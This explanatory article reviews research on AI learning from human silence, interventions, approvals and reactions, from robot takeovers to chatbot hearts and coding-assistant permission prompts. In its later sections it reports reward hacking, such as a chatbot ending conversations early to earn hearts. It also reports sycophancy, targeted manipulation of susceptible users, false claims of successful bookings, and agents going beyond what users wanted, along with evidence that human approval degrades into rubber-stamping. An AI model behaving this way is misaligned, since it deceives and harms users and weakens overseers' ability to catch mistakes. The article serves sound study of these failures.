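The robot learns a score Q for each action in each situation, with higher scores for worse actions, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Each part of a recorded drive puts a constraint on Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

| Part of the drive | Label | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's steps well before a takeover | Good enough | Q ≤ B |
| Robot's last 15 steps before a takeover | Bad | Q > B |
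| Expert's steps during the takeover | To be copied | Q of the expert's action is lower than Q of any other action |

Training penalises each violation by its size. With B at zero, a "good enough" step that scores 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.4, while steps that score −0.1 and −2 add nothing. Silence therefore marks both of those steps as acceptable without ranking them.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car taking a sharp right turn. The car planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres, so they assumed that its mistakes began about 15 steps before a takeover. This approximation can mislabel steps. If the expert takes over after step 60, steps 46 to 60 count as bad. If the car started to go wrong at step 40, the method labels six bad steps "good enough", and if it went wrong at step 55, the method labels nine acceptable steps "bad".

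They compared the method with HG-DAgger, which copies only the expert's driving during takeovers, and with plain copying of complete demonstrations. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying complete demonstrations | Over 1,680 (never succeeded) | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
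| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

The car that also learned from uninterrupted driving took longer to stop crashing but ended up driving much more smoothly. Takeovers are mostly abrupt recoveries, so a car that copies only those weaves about and learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. The uninterrupted stretches provide examples of ordinary, acceptable driving. In simulation, with a program as the expert, the method needed less expert effort and fewer total steps than the others.

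The car failed to learn when the simulated expert hardly ever stepped in, because it got almost no correction. An expert that stepped in at the slightest fault did more work and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. In a separate racing game, the expert was a neural network that often judged similar-looking situations differently. As a result, some bad steps passed as good, and performance levelled off below what a slower method eventually reached. The human expert in the model-car test had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible, which ordinary users don't have.

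### What an uninterrupted robot may still be doing wrong

Even a supervisor who never misses anything may be watching for only one kind of fault. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft that had to land, with a supervisor who stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. They trained the craft with *RLIF* (2023), a method that gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and zero otherwise. The craft learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never had to stop it, even though it never landed.

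If a supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best behaviour would avoid intervention. The fewer faults the supervisor reacts to, the more kinds of behaviour avoid intervention, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever more than one kind remains, any fixed rule for choosing among them will choose wrongly for some possible goal, so the learner needs information from another source.

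Their own method gets this information from a starting policy learned from demonstrations. It penalises departures from that policy as well as interventions. The policy already captured roughly how to land, and the craft learned to land. When they instead used a starting policy trained only to avoid interventions, the method did not improve on it, and the success rate stayed at about 50%.

A coding assistant could be in the same position as the spacecraft. If its user interrupts only when it is about to delete something, it can avoid interruptions by doing very little. The user's silence would show that the assistant was harmless, but not that it was helpful.

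### Why people let bad actions pass

Supervisors also miss faults they do care about, or decide not to act on them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a learning method around two of the reasons, effort and expectation. In their model, someone steps in when their own action would be much better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(person steps in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

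The number c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, such as 50% for zero, 84% for one and 98% for two. The full model also averages over the different actions the person might take. The table omits this averaging and shows how effort changes how much can be inferred from silence.

| Effort (c) | Chance of silence if the robot should do as well as the person | Chance of silence if it should do 3 points worse | Likelihood ratio |
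|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% | 37 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

If taking over is easy, a person's silence is strong evidence that they expected no serious mistake. It is almost no evidence if taking over requires a lot of effort, because people then let nearly everything pass. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, so silence about the plastic jar is weaker evidence that the robot moved well.

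The second reason is trust. A robot does not announce each movement beforehand, so a person who stays silent is judging the movement they expect. If a robot has put twenty glasses away safely, its owner will probably expect it to handle the twenty-first safely too, and may say nothing as it drops the glass. MILE trains one neural network to represent what the person expects and another to choose the robot's actions. But Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that these expectations are accurate, and they showed participants three runs of the robot beforehand to help make them so. They leave the effect of misplaced trust to later work.

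In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods after 15 episodes. However, the simulated supervisors stepped in according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real people. In a test with a person supervising a real robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the other methods hardly improved. In a study with ten participants, the model was better at predicting when they would step in than a neural network trained only on earlier interventions, and better than always guessing that they wouldn't. Participants took control 30–40% of the time, far more often than people would accept with a household robot. The model also doesn't account for the fact that people sometimes let a robot go on failing because they know they can still put things right later.

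Slow reactions cause a different problem, because interventions are attributed to the wrong steps. In the landing simulation, Pronovost and colleagues delayed every intervention by a fixed number of steps. The craft trained only to avoid interventions landed 62% of the time with no delay, 46% with a delay of four steps and 1% with a delay of 32. The version that stayed close to its starting policy landed about 99% of the time at every delay.

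They also made the supervisor miss interventions at random. Even when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for intervention, the version with a starting policy still landed 95% of the time. This result offers limited reassurance because each miss was independent of the last. Someone who turns away to answer the phone, like the teacher who is out all afternoon, will miss every bad step until they turn back.

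A designer can avoid these problems by giving uninterrupted steps no label. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this and tries to learn more from each intervention. Its system shows the supervisor where a simulated car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it continues as it is. The supervisor then has time to act before a crash and doesn't have to guess what the car is about to do. If the supervisor takes over, the system assumes that they would also prefer their own action to the car's in the next four predicted positions, and it adds a preference for each. Using positions further ahead covers more dangerous situations, but the supervisor's current action is less likely to be right for them. Four steps worked best for driving.

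With human supervisors, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them driven by people. Expert Intervention Learning completed 1% on the same task, although people drove 6,900 of its steps. This poor result can't be attributed to its reading of silence alone. In Spencer and colleagues' experiment, the car chose among 64 prepared manoeuvres and judged them by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas here it had to learn steering and acceleration from 259 sensor readings. The two methods also differ in what they learn from a takeover. Still, the result shows that a system can learn from a person watching it without treating their silence as approval.

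### When people accept a default

The driving studies assume that silence means approval, or model it, without checking what the silent supervisor thought. In *Bsmooth*, Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016) did check, using a film database that had to interpret ambiguous search terms such as "Tom Hanks", which could be an actor, a character or a title. They took 62 search terms and recruited ten paid workers for each. One group chose the best meaning or meanings from five options, with nothing selected in advance. Another group saw the same options with the system's best guess already marked, and could accept it by leaving it alone.

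If people accept defaults out of laziness, the second group should choose the marked option much more often. On average, its share was only 5.1 percentage points higher. But the system's guesses were right for about 60% of the terms, so many people may have accepted them because they agreed. Gonçalves and Jagadish therefore repeated the test with new workers and marked the system's lowest-ranked option, which they knew was wrong. Its share rose by 4.8 points.

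The second figure is the better guide to laziness. Suppose a fraction ℓ of people accept whatever is marked, and the rest choose as they would have without a default. Then:

share accepting the default = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × share who would have chosen it anyway

For "Angelina Jolie", 71% chose the marked meaning without a default and 80% with one. Gonçalves and Jagadish subtract one from the other and call the result 9% laziness, but the formula gives 31%, because most of the lazy people would have chosen that option anyway and so don't show up in the difference. When hardly anyone would choose the default, the difference and ℓ are nearly the same. (With only ten workers per term, one person shifts the share by ten points, so the figures for single terms are very rough.)

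Accepting a default is good evidence that it is right if people rarely accept wrong ones. Suppose 60% of defaults are right, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. An accepted default is then right 96% of the time.

Silence could be trusted here because the conditions were unusually good. The workers were looking at the item, since choosing a meaning was the whole task. Most of them could tell an actor from a film title, and correcting the system took one click. They were paid to finish, so they were less likely than users of a real search engine to leave in frustration. Every default in the second run was wrong, so a worker who did several terms would have had little reason to start trusting the defaults.

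### Approving what an AI agent does

People who supervise AI agents work under less favourable conditions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can run commands and change files, and for a long time it asked permission first unless users changed the settings. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

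A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 93% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 93% of them. Finding out whether people examine what they approve requires showing them a command they should refuse.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes an experiment whose results Anthropic released in August 2026. While 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the researchers secretly replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. A separate AI model that automatically checks commands blocked 89%. The testers worked in isolated environments, so some may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

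By then, users in ordinary work were approving 97% of requests for single commands, while people in the experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Taking 97% as the approval rate for routine commands gives a rough likelihood ratio of only 1.12. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a click on "approve" lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.9%. About 5% of people accepted a wrong default in the film database, whereas 86% accepted a dangerous command here, even though that took a deliberate click. The difference is probably due to the situation, since a permission request interrupts other work, nearly all of the earlier requests were harmless, and judging a long command takes expertise.

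People do object when they have something they can judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed for tasks with several steps. These plans are in ordinary language and come before the work begins, when changing course is easy. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they wanted to refine it, so the rejected plans weren't necessarily all bad.

Approval may also become a habit over months. The same article cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with an agent, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Better code, or a better sense of which tasks to give the agent, could explain part of this change.

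Many actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added rules that let certain commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A user's silence about a command in such a session reflects their choice of settings, which they may have made weeks before the command ran. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, so permission requests are becoming rarer.

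### Letting the agent run and stepping in

When an AI agent doesn't ask for permission, the user's main way to object is to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often people let Claude Code run with automatic approval and how often they interrupted it. The study covered millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

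People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, which may reflect a change in how they object rather than how often they disapprove. A user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and has little need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent while it works. A missing interruption therefore means different things in the two settings, and a learner would need information about which one the user had chosen.

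The difference has other possible explanations too. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may give it harder tasks. According to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default settings required manual approval, so some of the shift may reflect users changing the settings to suit them as they get to know the product.

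An interruption rate of 9% does not mean that users examined and accepted the other 91%. The median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stop lasted 45 seconds, and the longest lasted more than 45 minutes. The agent may finish a short stretch before the user has read what it is doing, and during a long one the user has probably gone to do something else, so the log can show no interruption even when the user was not checking the work.

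Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it did this twice as often as people interrupted it, although this ratio may not hold for every kind of task. It asks only about points it is unsure of, so a mistake it makes with confidence will be corrected only if someone notices it.

Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, Anthropic's automatic checker never treats silence as permission. It counts anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, partly to stop the agent from arguing that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier.

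The checker still let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. If a system can interpret explicit approval this broadly, it can interpret silence even more broadly, because silence does not specify any action.

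### Reading the faces of people who say nothing

Someone who doesn't press a button or interrupt may still frown. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether a program could learn from such reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or told them what the recordings were for.

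Each of the six researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the recordings alongside the taxi's movements and ranking the three kinds of object, disguised as coloured shapes, from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.21. One researcher reached 0.57, clearly better than chance, while another did worse than guessing. Faces evidently contain some information about what people think, but even attentive humans find it hard to read. A smile, for instance, can express frustration as well as pleasure.

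They then trained a neural network to predict the points from facial movements and head motion around each event. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance on unseen recordings of the same 17 people. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi adjusted its behaviour to their reactions as it drove, and in nine cases it earned more than a taxi moving at random would have. The network also worked to some extent on a different task, in which a robot arm sorted drinks cans for recycling. When the researchers combined the reactions of 14 viewers, its ranking of eight robot movements had a τ of 0.70.

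Facial reactions could help with the main weakness of silence as feedback, since a camera can often show whether anyone was looking. But the viewers in this study sat in an isolated room with nothing else to do and money at stake. Someone cooking dinner while a robot vacuums may frown for reasons unrelated to the robot. Cui and colleagues also warn that the same technique could collect people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

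## What happens when chat and coding assistants learn from users' reactions?

Companies that run chat assistants can't normally see their users' faces, and users seldom rate answers. In Meta's AI chatbot, users can hold a finger on an answer and attach a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do this for about 0.1% of answers.

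Programmers at Google reacted a little more often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers using a coding assistant built into the company's editor. The programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns. Nam and colleagues also used a language model to look for pleasure or annoyance in what the programmers typed next, and found one or the other in about 8% of turns.

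The balance between praise and complaint differs greatly between sources. At Google, annoyed messages outnumbered pleased ones by about seven to one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that 79.8% were positive.

| Assistant | Reaction | How often | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
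| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% of answers | All, by definition |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns | Not published |
| Google's coding assistant | Tone of the next message | 8% of turns | About one in eight |
| Claude | Thumbs | Not published | 79.8% |

Nam and colleagues suggest that programmers complain in their messages because they have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, whereas praise gets them nothing. A thumbs-down doesn't get them a better answer either, so annoyed users may prefer to type a correction. The feedback channel may explain only part of the contrast, because the products and their users also differ. The selection formula implies that neither 79.8% nor one in eight is an estimate of the share of answers that satisfied people.

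Even the 8% may be too low. Two of the researchers checked 50 turns from each category by hand and agreed with 75% of the language model's neutral labels. About 75% of all turns had that label. If the sample was typical, the model missed praise or annoyance in roughly a fifth of all turns, more than twice as many as it found.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, and the chatbot's answer. The label was 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not. The paper defines 0 as negative feedback, but nearly all the zeros must come from users who didn't react.

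A model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of their million training examples. This makes the scores much too high as probabilities. If the model fits its training data well, the true odds of a heart are:

true odds = scored odds × (0.1/99.9) ÷ (10/90)

An answer that scores 50% has scored odds of 1, so its true chance of a heart is only about 0.9%. This gap doesn't change the order of the scores, which matters most here because the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one.

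Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes one kind of bias. People send hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so even an excellent answer about tax will score low. But the three answers competing with it are about tax too. The comparison doesn't remove a bias towards answers that encourage people to react. Like the effective scores of eBay's sellers, the chatbot's score can rise because more people are satisfied or because more of the satisfied ones respond. (ImplicitRM, a more recent method, tries to separate the two.)

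P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on P[Love], its average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users sent hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both send more hearts and keep using it.

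They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, but each gave P[Love] a different weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
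| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. Users often send a heart as they leave, and answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. With the higher weight on P[Love], the chatbot began to end conversations too early. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

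The farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. An extra 2% of answers with twice the usual chance of a heart would raise the total by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] distinguished poorly between true and false answers, so it rewarded accuracy only weakly.

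It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores. Safety scores still fell in both versions. The paper describes the method as raising hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on the paper's own measure of helpfulness.

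### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

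OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward mentioned earlier, that the automated tests before the launch generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

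OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. It believed the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI reported no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

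Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said more bluntly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also says that OpenAI regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The ratings may therefore have influenced models before this update too, in which case the problem was how much weight OpenAI gave them.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching the error because a model trained to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well in a trial that counts them.

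The Claude ratings support OpenAI's suspicion that users reward some answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier to find conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, which they often said they regretted. So ratings can reflect harm that users notice, but users may still reward answers when they haven't noticed the harm.

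These are ratings of whole conversations from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of harmful ones much. Training had apparently not given the model the strong bias that the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but using it did little to prevent harmful answers.

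OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block a launch over behaviour problems, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### When only a few users reward harm

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially high or low ratings using KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Conversations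 with ratings in between had no effect on the training, so the method ignored anything like the mild reactions that real users seldom report.

The researchers built four settings in which users would sometimes reward bad behaviour, and the model learned to supply it within a few rounds:

| Setting | Why users reward bad behaviour | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Some want support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
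| Booking a trip | They can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | They enjoy the harmful choice at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | They like agreement | To endorse extreme views |

Williams and colleagues also varied the share of susceptible users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The users' descriptions implied who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences between the groups.

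Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that always gives sound advice gets an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can recognise the susceptible users and encourages only them gets 1, so training favours targeting them even though they are only 2% of users. If the model can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone gets −0.96, so training favours giving everyone sound advice.

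In real products, susceptible users may also give more feedback than others. If 2% of users are susceptible and they give feedback five times as often as the rest, they will supply about 9% of the ratings. Williams and colleagues did not test this, since every simulated conversation received a rating.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model then tried to talk users out of booking instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original, and they found no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible.

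The experiment shows what training on gameable ratings can do but doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers designed the users to be gameable, and they call the feedback in the risky-choice setting unrealistic. Meta's live test involved real people and produced much milder effects, although it combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

A later study found a problem like the one in the booking setting, even though its simulated users weren't designed to reward failure. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models carried out 30 tasks a day for these users. A separate model judged from the users' reactions which attempts they seemed to approve of, and the small models trained on those attempts each night. In a customer-service benchmark, customers could see the conversation but not the database where the assistant was supposed to make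 changes. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for.

On shopping tasks, users knew whether they had got the right product, but their politeness made their reactions hard to interpret. One version of the separate model mistook remarks like "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A revised version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. The examples that the revised version accepted were still mostly correct by then, so the problem was that there were too few of them.

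### What users say next

A user's next message can contain far more information than a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides this feedback into five kinds. A user may praise the answer, rephrase the request, ask for something missing, say the answer is wrong, or say it is wrong and explain how to fix it.

Feedback is very common when counted this way. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages, most of it negative. WildFeedback's automatic search had found feedback in fewer than 4% of conversations. The two figures differ partly because Liu and colleagues count any rephrasing or request for more detail as feedback, and chose conversations with at least one follow-up. Automatic methods also miss a lot of feedback.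 Liu and colleagues' own classifier found only about 36% of what they had identified by hand.

Praise in these messages can be misleading. The requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, another public collection, many of these users were trying to get past a model's safety training and praised it to keep it going. Training a model to repeat whatever drew praise would teach it to give in to such requests.

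Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They asked whether a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, could use a complaint to write a better answer, and whether training on these answers would improve two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral. MT-Bench tests models on short questions written by researchers, and WildBench tests them on longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both. All rows except the first use conversations from WildChat.

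| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled good or bad by the user's reply | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

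The third row is the fairest baseline, because it shows how much the smaller models gain just from copying a stronger one. Using the complaints beat this baseline on short questions but did much worse on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state their wishes clearly in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. With LMSYS conversations, the complaints helped only Vicuna on the short questions.

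Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints were useful but the tests did not detect this. They inserted errors into good answers and asked a model to improve them, with or without feedback explaining the fix. A large model corrected 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, and a small one corrected 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. When the feedback came from complaints in real conversations, the large model's rates were 89% with it and 70% without, and the small model's were 53% and 26%.

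They then asked a stronger language model which version was better in the real cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected version in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's, often preferring better style to corrected substance. Both benchmarks used by Liu and colleagues rely on a language model to score answers, so their scores may also have understated the value of the complaints.

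This reply is not conclusive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on them. For real complaints, they judged the new answer by whether it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. Their automated measure also agreed poorly with human checkers on those cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

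They also had a model judge whether each real complaint would apply to other people asking the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that person should get a vegan recipe, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one. This may be another reason rewriting answers to suit complaints lowered scores on WildBench, where the requests come from other users.

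A complaint helps more when it explains how to fix the problem. Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the large model's correction rate from 86.3% to 89.7%, about a third of the gain from feedback that explained the fix.

### The user who simply leaves

A system that learns from users' follow-up messages gets no feedback on the last answer in a conversation. At Google, this rules out about 6,300 of the 36,000 answers. These are the answers for which it matters most whether the answer solved the problem or made the user give up. About a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so they contained no usable follow-up.

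The length of a conversation is weak evidence of whether the user is satisfied. Conversations with an annoyed tone averaged about ten turns, compared with about six for pleased ones and four for neutral ones. People having trouble often stay and keep trying, so leaving early may well be a good sign. But longer conversations also give people more chances to become annoyed.

Whether people come back later gives a little more information. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of programmers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Those with a more positive tone were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in whether they returned. Programmers may also return to an assistant they dislike if it is the one built into their editor.

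Kongsilp's separate model labels silence, "hmm" and leaving without a word as unclear, and the assistant learns nothing from them. This avoids treating a user who gave up as satisfied, but it discards every success that people accept without comment. The runs eventually suffered from a lack of examples.

### When an unused suggestion counts as a mistake

Developers of autocomplete tools for code make a much bolder assumption, which is that a programmer who doesn't accept a suggestion didn't want it. Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it in the editor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. In September 2025, Cursor released a version trained on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with three rewards: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if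 they don't, and 0 if the model shows nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so the model earns most by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance and otherwise staying out of the way. Designers can set any threshold t by giving 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for an ignored one. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

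The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and ignored 70, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore 49.

One open-source system goes further in defining what silence means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds or starts making other edits. The training data can therefore include a rejection when the programmer was still reading a long suggestion.

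Treating silence as rejection makes more sense for code suggestions than for chat answers. An ignored suggestion disappears, so a programmer who wants it has a good reason to press Tab, while a chat answer stays on the screen whether or not the user sends a heart. With the supervised robots, doing nothing let the robot's action go ahead, which is why some researchers read it as consent.

Suppose that half of chat answers and half of code suggestions are what the user wanted. The reaction rates in the table are invented, but those for hearts combine to give Meta's overall rate of 0.1%.

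| Reaction | Chance if the user wanted it | Chance if not | Probability that the user wanted it, given no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart on a chat answer | 0.15% | 0.05% | 49.97% |
| Tab on a code suggestion | 80% | 5% | 17% |

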